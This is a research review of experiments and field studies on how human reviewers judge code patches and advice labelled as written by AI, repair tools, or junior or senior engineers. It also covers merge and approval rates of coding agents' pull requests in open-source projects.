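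The suggestions were unrelated to the right answer, so the experiments cannot show whether a claim of expertise helps or harms decisions. Logg and colleagues' experiments cannot show this either. According to Hou and Jung, the advice in those experiments was always close to the truth, so people who followed the algorithm more closely also gave better answers.

Claims of expertise explain only part of the conflict. In one of the ten comparisons that found aversion, people preferred a financial expert to a statistical model even though both were described as making good stock price predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues also showed people the algorithm's mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues generally did not. Hou and Jung point out that in the first research on aversion, the alternative to the algorithm was often the participant's own opinion. People can rate machines above strangers and still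 prefer their own judgment to both.

### Rating advice and following it

An experiment with physicians shows that people's ratings of advice can differ from its effect on their decisions. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had, and the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not clearly protect them from its errors.

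The same gap between ratings and decisions appears when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. The study did not isolate the effect of the label, because the model also gave more facts and reasons than the human advisers did. Some participants also doubted what the researchers told them about their adviser, and only 64% of those who had chatted with a person believed that they had. Experimenters should therefore check whether participants believed a label before concluding that it had no effect.

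*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a study of automated advice, also found that trust and compliance were only weakly related. It cites a meta-analysis that found an even weaker average relation. Different factors affect trust and compliance. A heavy workload can make people comply more without trusting the system more, and a drop in reliability can reduce trust without reducing compliance.

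The effect of a source can also depend on what it recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that AI advice had no significant effect on expert investors when it recommended an investment. The experts believed that recommending an investment required tacit knowledge, which they thought AI could not use, so they examined the aspects that called for such knowledge themselves. They were more willing to accept the AI's advice when it recommended against investing, and advice from humans showed no such pattern. In terms of the heuristic–systematic model, the source did not give the experts as much confidence as they wanted, so they kept examining the investment. A label that names a tool's limits might similarly prompt code reviewers to examine a patch themselves.

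### "Specialised AI" against "general AI"

The closest parallel to the security-tool label is a recent experiment on medical advice that compared two AI sources differing only in their claimed speciality. The researchers randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" specialised in health care, or ChatGPT, and asked how credible they found the advice and its source. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that the specialised label did not raise trust above the level for the general-purpose chatbot. The most important factor was whether the advice seemed intuitively right.

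With about 500 people per source, the nurse experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the label is unlikely to have had a large effect on these ratings. But the participants only rated the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the specialist's advice more often. Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians showed that the same label can affect ratings and diagnoses differently.

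Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-known policy questions, such as drug imports or geoengineering. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. The researchers measured support for the policy before and after reading, which is closer to a decision than a trust rating is. However, no group saw the message attributed to an ordinary AI model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "expert".

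In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people rated advice in different styles with a correct label, a false label or no label. Correct labels did not significantly change the gap between expert-style and AI-style advice on any of ten ratings. False labels did so on one rating, but with ten tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Readers could still see the style of the advice regardless of the label, and may have relied on it.

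A claim that a source has been tested may carry more weight than a claim that it is specialised, because testing bears more directly on how often the source is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task, with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. Descriptions of the aid varied in several ways, including how thoroughly it had been tested. For both human and AI aids, people's decisions depended on whether the description made the aid sound highly competent. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards aversion, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

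The failure of the "AI nurse" label is still hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam experiment, in which a single sentence about a security tool changed so many choices. The alternatives differed, since ChatGPT is famous and widely used, whereas the students had no opinion of six obscure repair tools and had to adopt one of the patches. Most adults also have some sense of whether health advice sounds right, and they used it. The students had much less to go on when they read a patch, and the heuristic–systematic model predicts that a label will have the most influence in that situation.

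## Experiments that label code as human-made, AI-made or written by a senior developer

The students in the Amsterdam experiment compared one repair tool with another. Most other experiments on labelled code use an origin label, which names a person, a machine or an AI model as the author. Code suits this kind of experiment because researchers can show everyone the same patch and change only the stated author.

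### "Bill" against GenProg

Early experiments used GenProg, which makes small random edits to a program until it passes its tests. In 2019 Ryan and colleagues had 24 student programmers review five patches to C programs. Half the students thought GenProg had made the patches, and half thought a programmer called Bill had. GenProg had made all five, as Alarcon and colleagues explain. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who credited GenProg rated the patches' trustworthiness at 4.87 on average, and those who credited Bill rated it at 3.44.

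The difference was not significant among 24 professional programmers who reviewed the same patches. Each group had only 12 people per label, too few to conclude from this result that professionals and students react differently.

Participants rated their trust in the author by saying, on a scale from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to give the author a critical task. Before they read any code, they rated Bill higher than GenProg. Afterwards, Bill's score fell from 3.31 to 2.10 among the students and from 3.38 to 1.83 among the professionals, while GenProg's hardly changed. GenProg's patches often look odd to programmers, who may have expected that of a machine but taken it as a sign of poor skill in a person.

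Alarcon and colleagues then ran a version in which Bill's patches really were human. They randomly assigned 51 programmers to review either human or GenProg repairs of the same bugs, with these average results:

| | Human patches, credited to Bill | GenProg patches, credited to GenProg |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the patch (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.95 |
| Trust in the author (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 2.54 |
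| Would use the patch | 76% | 41% |

The label is only one possible cause of the 35-point gap in the last row, because the two groups read different code. Participants made 90 negative remarks about how well GenProg's patches worked and 42 about how well the human patches worked. The researchers had also introduced Bill as an experienced programmer at a government contractor, so his label signalled competence as well as human origin.

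Students rated patches attributed to Bill below those attributed to GenProg when GenProg had written both. In the other experiment, a person had written Bill's patches, and programmers rated them above GenProg's. The preference for human patches seems to come mostly from the code rather than the name, though the participants and rating questions differed between the experiments.

Alarcon and colleagues considered all the patches reliable, because they closely matched ones that experts had judged correct or at least viable. By that standard, the 59% of GenProg patches that participants refused counted as under-compliance, the rejection of correct suggestions. But a reviewer can have good reasons to refuse a working patch, for instance that nobody will be able to maintain it.

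### Sixty pull requests in a brain scanner

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues had 37 computer science students review 60 real pull requests in a brain scanner. The changes averaged fewer than three lines. Before each one, the students saw its supposed author for five seconds: a photograph of a woman, a photograph of a man, or a computer avatar that stood for a repair tool. They then had 25 seconds to read the pull request and accept or reject it. Each pull request appeared under one label for some students and a different label for the rest. The researchers told the students only that the study was about how programmers make such decisions.

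| Supposed author | Accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

The three acceptance rates differ significantly, although the effect is small, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept pull requests from machines. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the acceptance rate for machines was only 1.7 percentage points lower than for men. If each label received a third of the 1,722 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 6 points lower to 3 points higher. Most of the machines' disadvantage comes from averaging the men with the women, whose pull requests were accepted unusually often. If the researchers had used only photographs of men, they would probably have reported no bias against machines.

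The students' accounts of their biases did not match their decisions. In a questionnaire after the scan, they acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as any gender bias. But their decisions differed more between code attributed to women and to men (4.7 points) than between code attributed to men and to machines.

The experiment's design could explain some of these small differences. Each label appeared on only 40 of the 60 pull requests, so the three acceptance rates are based on partly different code. The 36 students who finished should have made 2,160 decisions, but a fifth are missing from the analysis, perhaps because time ran out. The acceptance rates also don't separate good changes from bad ones, so they can't show whether any label made decisions worse.

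Huang and colleagues also write that expert programmers are less accepting of machine-made patches. They cite the 2019 experiment with Bill, but the professionals in that experiment showed no significant preference either way.

### Labels that change how people read

A label can change how a reviewer reaches a verdict without changing the verdict itself. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram, Hong and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten students as they reviewed six patches to JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. The students had up to ten minutes per patch and could open any file in the project. For each student, the researchers randomly attributed three patches to jGenProg, a Java repair tool, and three to "David Gilbert". The researchers describe Gilbert as invented, but JFreeChart's founder has the same name, so a student who knew the project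 could have taken the label as a sign of expertise.

The students accepted 60% of the patches labelled as machine-made and 52% of those labelled as human-made, and spent almost the same time on each kind. With about 30 decisions per label, the true acceptance rate for patches labelled as machine-made could be anywhere from 17 points lower to 33 points higher than the rate for those labelled as human-made.

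They seemed to look longer at the changed class and its methods when they thought a person had written the patch, and longer at the tests when they thought a tool had. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Bertram and colleagues report an interaction between label and attention with F(1, 5) = 2.149 and p < 0.05, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.2. One of the printed numbers must be wrong. A separate test of the time spent on the class and its methods was significant.

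If the shift is real, it could help or harm the review, and eye-tracking data would look much the same either way. Suppose two reviewers of Patch A, the invoice fix without the final slash, turn to the tests because a tool wrote the patch. One may ask what the tests leave out and notice that none of them tries a neighbouring folder. The other may see three passing tests and merge the patch.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that a label could also change how well people worked. They gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small Java projects in which an early version of GitHub Copilot had written some of the code. The code contained 12 bugs. The researchers told only half of the participants that Copilot had written it. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised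 an AI model had written the code.

| | Told that Copilot wrote it | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Time with the eyes fixed on the material, per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Time reading the task instructions | 49 seconds | 67 seconds |

The first row shows that people who knew a model had written the code fixed about one and a half more bugs on average (p = 0.042). The label seems to have worked as a warning and made them read more closely. But all the code they checked was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help. If half of it had been correct, the same suspicion might have led them to rewrite working code. The informed group also used Copilot nearly twice as often during the repairs. That difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.093), but if it is real, some of the improvement may have come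 from the tool and not from closer reading.

Tang and colleagues compared the groups on many measures of behaviour and counted any difference with p < 0.10 as partly significant, so the smaller differences are better taken as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

### Complex code and wrong suggestions

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Neha Singh and three colleagues had 385 participants review a set of code changes that included a proposed revision, a specific edit that answers a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let people accept these revisions with a single click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as human or AI, and they accounted for whether the revision was correct.

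Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The labels had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no statistical support for a larger effect in complex code.

A change to the invoice website shows how complexity can have this effect. In Patch A, everything the reviewer needs is on one line. The folder's path could instead come from a settings file, where it does end in a slash, and another function could tidy the path and remove the slash before the check runs. The flaw would be the same, but finding it would mean following one value through three files. A reviewer who stopped at the settings file would conclude that the patch is right. One who got lost might accept it because it looks reasonable and somebody has already done the work.

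Over-compliance rises with both of those reviewers, but they would need different help. The first has misunderstood the code, which is a loss of sensitivity, while the second accepts the suggestion when unsure, which lowers the criterion. Splitting a large change into smaller ones could help the first reviewer, and a rule that unclear changes go back to the author could help the second.

The lack of an interaction between label and code complexity does not fit the heuristic–systematic model, which predicts that people rely more on a source when the evidence is hard to read. Singh and colleagues had suspected something similar, but their sample could easily have been too small to detect it. If each participant judged one revision, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in overall acceptance between the two labels. For incorrect revisions alone,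 assuming they were half of the total, the difference would have to be about 20 points. To detect a larger label effect in complex code than in simple code, the gap between the two effects would have to be twice as large as these figures. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference the size of the one Huang and colleagues found.

### The price of admitting to AI use

Programmers now often write code with an AI model and submit it under their own names. Several experiments have measured how labelling such code affects the programmer's reputation. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, set out to test two earlier results that suggest different conclusions.

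Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 preregistered experiments in 2025, on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not, even when the AI had only proofread their work. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear, and Schilke and Reimann expect it to persist as AI spreads. In another 2025 study, Gai and colleagues examined code review at a large Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves accounted for nearly all of this difference. They rated engineers who had used AI 0.46 standard deviations lower, while adopters, who made up 41% of the workforce, rated them 0.02 lower.

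The two results therefore lead to different forecasts for a company where almost everyone uses AI. Butler and colleagues ran their experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025, with 447 software engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four short pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs, and rated both the code and its author. The accompanying message ended either with "AI was used to assist with code generation" or with a sentence saying that the author had not used AI.

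The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any rating. The estimated penalty to the author's competence rating was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.130 to a bonus of 0.061. This interval excludes a penalty as large as the one in China.

Gai and colleagues' figures predict this result well. If adopters impose a penalty of 0.02 and everyone else 0.46, a workforce with 97.8% adopters should show an average penalty of about 0.03. But the prediction depends on who counts as an adopter. Only 55% of the Microsoft engineers said they used AI often or always when writing code. If only they counted, the predicted penalty would be 0.22, well outside the interval. So if familiarity explains the difference between the companies, occasional use must be enough to reduce the penalty.

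Many of the engineers may also never have noticed the sentence. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had, but found mentions of AI in 28 of 238 optional written comments on code with the AI sentence and 7 of 236 on code without it. So at least some engineers had read it, but any who missed it would have pulled the estimate towards zero.

A reviewer could rate an author slightly lower for using AI without being biased, because good code is weaker evidence of the author's skill when they had help. Rating the code itself lower would be harder to defend once the reviewer had read it. At Microsoft, neither rating changed. Where a penalty does exist, authors have a reason to hide their use of AI, which would make the remaining labels less informative.

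### The same code from a junior and a principal engineer

The Microsoft engineers also saw each author's job title, either "Level 1 Engineer" or "Principal Engineer", which are far apart on the company's ladder. The title did affect their ratings. They rated "principal" engineers 0.178 standard deviations higher for competence and their code 0.148 higher. The difference for code means that a randomly chosen review of a "principal" engineer's code would be more favourable than one of a "Level 1" engineer's code about 54% of the time.

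Identical code scored lower for quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a junior author. The security score is relevant to patch review, but the lower readability score is the clearest sign of bias. A reviewer can't see every weakness in a piece of code, so a senior author's title is some evidence that hidden flaws are less likely. But the reviewer can judge readability directly by reading the code, so the title adds no useful evidence about it.

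However, the engineers left about as many comments on "senior" code as on "junior" code, and were no more likely to recommend the senior author for a job. They did not have to approve or reject the code, and the published analysis covers ratings and comment counts but not how many of the planted bugs they found. The experiment therefore shows that an author's title changes opinions of code, but not whether it makes people merge worse code.

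Butler and colleagues compare their result with an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior ones. They suggest that bias could explain roughly a third of that gap, but describe this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, it may be too high, because the calculation converts competence ratings into pushback, and the number of comments, the closest measure of pushback in their own experiment, did not depend on the title.

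In an attention check that asked for the author's level, the engineers gave the answer that matched the title only 48.1% of the time. Their ratings of the code's quality correlated much more strongly with the level they named (0.414) than with the level in the title (0.085). Butler and colleagues think many people thought they were being asked for their own estimate of the author's skill, as one developer had in a pilot. The question's wording may have contributed, since it directed people to the commit message, while the title was in the page header. If some engineers hadn't noticed the title, its effect on the others was larger than the average effect.

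Butler and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Yabesi and colleagues in which an author's seniority affected how long university students spent on the code, but not how they judged it. Butler and colleagues suspect that rank means less to students, who have not worked in a company hierarchy.

### Why the results disagree

Four of these experiments recorded whether people would accept or use code from a machine and from a person. The intervals below are approximate and were calculated as if every decision were independent, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

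| Experiment | Same code under both labels? | Acceptance of machine or AI code, compared with human code |
|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues | No | 35 points lower |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly | 4 points lower (8 lower to no difference) |
| Bertram and colleagues | Yes | 8 points higher (17 lower to 33 higher) |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No supported difference, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way |

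Much of the disagreement between the estimates is within their uncertainty. A true penalty of 3 or 4 points would fit the last three rows. No penalty would also fit them if the photographs of women explain as much of Huang and colleagues' result as they seem to. The only large gap comes from the experiment in which the code differed.

Whether the researchers measured opinions or acceptance explains more of the difference in results. Labels quite often changed opinions, including trust in Bill, the rated readability of the JFreeChart patches and the rated competence of authors in China. But opinions could conflict even within one experiment. Bertram and colleagues' students found the "human" patches more readable, but rated the "machine" patches higher overall and would sooner have given a critical task to the tool. A reviewer who holds all three opinions could reasonably accept either kind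 of patch, which may be why acceptance hardly changed. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, many practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests but said they apply the same technical checks to them.

The labels also meant different things. GenProg and jGenProg were tools that worked alone, and most participants had probably never used them. The Microsoft label described a colleague who had some help and remained responsible for the result. Butler and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why their engineers imposed no penalty while Huang and colleagues' students did. Schilke and Reimann's experiments count against that explanation, because participants trusted a person who disclosed AI use less than an AI agent that did the whole job. The two cases are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that one pull request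 may combine generated code, a person's prompts and later edits by hand, and that a reviewer sees only the result.

Familiarity with AI plausibly explains the difference between the Chinese company and Microsoft, but it explains the older experiments less well. If people distrust unfamiliar tools, the students in 2019 should have rated GenProg lower, but they preferred it to Bill. People unfamiliar with a tool may instead lack firm expectations, and so judge by the description they have just heard or the code in front of them.

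Averages may also hide differences between individual reviewers. Some people expect AI code to be worse than a colleague's, and others expect it to be better. More than a third of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed reported equal or higher initial trust in AI-written pull requests. If an experiment includes both kinds of reviewer and the label influences both, their reactions can cancel out and leave an average near zero. The Microsoft analysis could not have revealed this, because its statistical model gave each engineer a separate baseline but assumed that the AI sentence affected all of them equally.

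### Claimed competence and human or machine origin

The Microsoft results suggest that reviewers care more about an author's supposed competence than about whether AI was involved. Hou and Jung's experiments on advice, in which changing the descriptions turned a preference for the algorithm into a preference for the humans, also suggest this. There is good reason to expect it, because a label should influence a reviewer to the extent that it indicates how often the author is right. Nearly everyone will take "principal engineer" to mean that the author is better than most, but reviewers disagree about what "AI" implies, which covers everything from GenProg to the strongest current models.

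But the Microsoft experiment did not compare the two labels on equal terms. The title appeared next to the author's name and photograph in a header that stayed on the screen, and the instructions had told the engineers to expect it. The AI label was one sentence at the end of a message. The titles were also far apart in seniority, whereas the AI label disclosed only some assistance. Only the title had a statistically significant effect, but that does not prove its effect was stronger. The results are consistent with an AI penalty of up to 0.130 standard deviations, nearly three quarters of the estimated effect of seniority.

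Some other results don't fit the hypothesis. The "AI nurse" label implied competence in health care but gained no more trust than ChatGPT's name. In the brain-scanner experiment, acceptance differed more between women and men than between men and machines, although the photographs gave no information about skill. Alarcon and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of being human from the effect of being experienced, because Bill was both.

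To settle the question, researchers would have to vary competence and origin separately and display them equally prominently, which none of the experiments described here did. Some reviewers would see a patch labelled as the work of a junior engineer, and others would see the same patch labelled as the work of a principal engineer, a general-purpose AI model or an AI model specialised in security.

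Until somebody tests a specialist label, the null results for AI labels are weak grounds for assuming that it is harmless. "This came from a security tool" identifies a machine but also implies competence, so it resembles the senior-developer label more than the AI label. Reviewers who disagree about AI in general may still expect a security tool to be good at security, and the label would then push most of them in the same direction.

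## How reviewers decide on AI-written fixes in real projects

In most of the experiments on labelled code, participants saw a patch, its supposed author and little else. Reviewers in a real project can also look at the tests, the description and the contributor's history, and they may know who will maintain the code. Open-source projects keep public records of their pull requests, so researchers can study these decisions on a large scale. But they can rarely use those records to separate the effect of a contributor's name from the effects of other differences between contributors and their patches.

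### Signals besides the label

Suppose Patch C, the correct fix for the invoice website, arrives as a pull request from a coding agent. The reviewer can check whether the tests pass and whether any of them covers access to a neighbouring folder. The patch adds one line, so it is quicker to read than a rewrite of the whole download system would be. The description may explain why the final slash matters, and the history shows how many of the agent's earlier patches the project merged. The reviewer may also know which colleague asked for the fix and whether that person could repair the function if it broke.

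Some of these signals predict acceptance much better than others. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 fixes for slow code that six AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The projects merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Tests made no clear difference, with 55% acceptance for fixes that changed tests and 58% for those that did not. Size mattered somewhat, with 62% acceptance for the most local fixes and 51% for those that changed three or more files. The agent's record in the project mattered most, with acceptance rising from 31–37% for agents with the shortest records to 70% for those with the longest.

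A record of past patches is better evidence of accuracy than a name, so reviewers who relied on it may have been sensible to do so. But in a project that merges nearly everything, every agent has a good record. Acceptance rose just as steeply, from 33% to 84%, with the share of other agent-written pull requests the project had already merged. The data cannot show whether reviewers had learned to trust a particular agent or were lenient with all of them.

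The same pattern existed before coding agents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's past dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than tests did.

### What practitioners say they do

In a survey that Rahman and colleagues published in October 2026, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. More than three quarters of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

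| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
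| Pauses the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When the researchers compared each person's two answers, 64.9% had given AI-written pull requests lower initial trust.

The rise in blocking could mean that reviewers have a higher acceptance threshold for AI-written code, or that they apply the same threshold but start out thinking the patch is less likely to be correct. Either explanation would fit the 61.1% who said they require more evidence for AI-written changes.

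The survey also asked what influences initial trust. For human-written pull requests, 77.9% of respondents chose the author's track record. For AI-written ones, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% chose the reputation of the AI tool. If these answers are accurate, a specialist label would matter less to many reviewers than knowing that a competent colleague had prompted the AI. The students in the Amsterdam experiment had no such colleague, so the tool's name was nearly all they knew about the source.

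These are self-reports, and people do not always know what sways them. In the brain-scanner experiment, students acknowledged a bias against machines that hardly showed in their decisions. The survey also asked about human and AI authorship side by side, which made its purpose obvious. Some answers are hard to reconcile. More respondents said their own reasoning would justify approving AI-written code than human-written code, yet fewer said they would work through the AI-written code's difficult logic in their heads (46.2% versus 56.4%).

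The sample may not be typical either. The researchers collected 3,873 email addresses and also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. Reviewers with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer.

### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Much of the evidence on actual decisions comes from a dataset called AIDev. *AIDev* (2026) describes 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents, collected up to August 2025. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, took 9,799 of them from popular projects that had either merged or closed them:

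| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3,989 | 71% |
| Cursor | 788 | 71% |
| Claude Code | 213 | 61% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,429 | 59% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 54% |

For fixes in particular, *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.4%, which Abujadallah and colleagues calculated from the same dataset.

Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejections by hand and found a clear fault by the agent in only 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The table should therefore not be read as a ranking of quality.

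The researchers found no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made changes in 165 of the 167 merged Codex pull requests they inspected, compared with 11 of 49 from Copilot and 79.1% across all five agents. The difference between Codex and Copilot may be because a developer usually starts Codex directly and may read its code before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot can take a reported problem and open a pull request itself.

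Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them, merged and unmerged. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews only by AI agents for another 22.7%. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. The share that somebody read must be higher, because a maintainer can read a patch and merge it without leaving a comment.

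Human-written code also often lacks recorded human review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of all the humans'. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A reviewer can give such an instruction without studying the patch.

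### Approval in five projects

Qi and colleagues compared how the same maintainers handled agent-written and human-written pull requests, using those that five projects received in the first half of 2025. Nearly all of the agent-written ones came from Devin. The projects merged 41% of the 1,059 agent-written pull requests and 80% of the 953 human-written ones.

Just over half of this 39-point gap comes from pull requests that nobody except the author had approved. Projects merged 61% of those from humans, usually because the authors merged their own work, but only 12% of those from agents. The rest of the gap comes from how often someone other than the author approved a pull request, which was 35% of the time for agents and 53% for humans. Projects merged nearly all approved pull requests, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans'.

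Even the difference in approval varies greatly between projects. The last row below is calculated from the published totals.

| Project | Agents' pull requests approved | Humans' pull requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| crewAI | 11% | 72% |
| Airbyte | 43% | 10% |
| The other three together | about 44% | about 56% |

At Airbyte, people merged most of their own pull requests without anyone's approval, so their low approval rate doesn't mean that colleagues distrusted them. Without crewAI, the overall approval rates would be almost equal, at about 44% for agents and 45% for humans. If reviewers were generally reluctant to approve AI-written code, the gap should not depend so heavily on one project, although such reluctance could still exist within each project.

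### What differs besides the name

One case at crewAI comes close to a natural experiment. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to the proposal's description, duplicated information in a language model's prompt. Within two minutes, a maintainer's account announced in a comment a review "by a crew of AI Agents". Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

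The code was the same, so its quality can't explain the different outcomes, but the label might not explain them either. A person can ask a colleague for a quick review, answer questions and merge the patch. Perhaps nobody at crewAI had opened Devin's version, in which case the project neglected the patch without judging it.

In larger comparisons, the patches also differ, as agents and people may work on different tasks and their code may differ in size and quality. Comparing pull requests from the same submitter only partly solves this problem. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same developers. But those developers may have given Claude Code the tasks they cared about less, or checked its code less carefully before submitting it.

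*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Code authors adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Nearly all of the AI reviewers' conversations concerned human-written code, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers accept AI-written patches.

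AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673, but developers adopted almost the same number from each group, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Human reviewers suggested exact code in only a fifth of the conversations they started, perhaps when they were fairly sure of it, while AI reviewers did so in more than half. A human reviewer can also often withhold approval until the author makes the change, which gives the author another reason to make it.

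The quality of the suggestions also explains part of the gap. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, and in 16.4% no change was necessary. Bias against AI might account for some of the remaining cases, but developers were right to reject the faulty suggestions.

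### Judging patches without knowing the author

Hiding the author removes one of these differences. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three established Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for old problems in those projects, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones.

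The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests, depending on the model. After adjusting for the 68% baseline, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI patches included poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the original problem.

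Maintainers can therefore reject AI-written patches much more often than human ones even when nobody tells them who wrote the code. But some may have guessed by recognising a patch their project had merged or noticing habits typical of AI-written code. METR did not ask them to guess the author of each patch, so a bias against code that looked machine-made remains possible.

The comparison also put the AI models at more of a disadvantage than ordinary work would, because they had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their patches in response to reviewers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches, and the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%.

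Maintainers refused nearly a third of the patches their own projects had once merged, which shows how much these decisions vary. Two careful reviewers may disagree about a patch, or one reviewer may decide differently on another day. If an experiment shows each label to only a few reviewers, this variation could easily look like an effect of the label.

Acceptance does not prove that a patch is right either. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. In 14 of the 30, the description left out a change in behaviour. One fix changed a rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, so that it let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. The researchers chose fixes that they could run and that changed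 tests, so these numbers don't give a general failure rate. Still, reviewers missed the kind of fault that a quick reading and a few passing tests would not reveal.

### Repairnator and Getafix

Around 2018, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues ran Repairnator, a bot that looked for open-source Java projects whose automatic tests had failed and tried to repair the code. They submitted its patches under the name of an invented developer, Luc Esape, because they expected maintainers to judge patches more strictly if they knew a bot had written them. Maintainers merged five of the patches.

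The disguise may have helped, but Repairnator did not submit comparable patches under a bot's name at the same time, so the five successes have no baseline. According to Qi and colleagues, Wyrich and colleagues later found, in 2021, that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from humans. This gap fits the team's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the bots also did different work.

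The disguise also made it unclear who was responsible for the code. One project asked Luc Esape to sign a contributor agreement, which a bot cannot meaningfully do.

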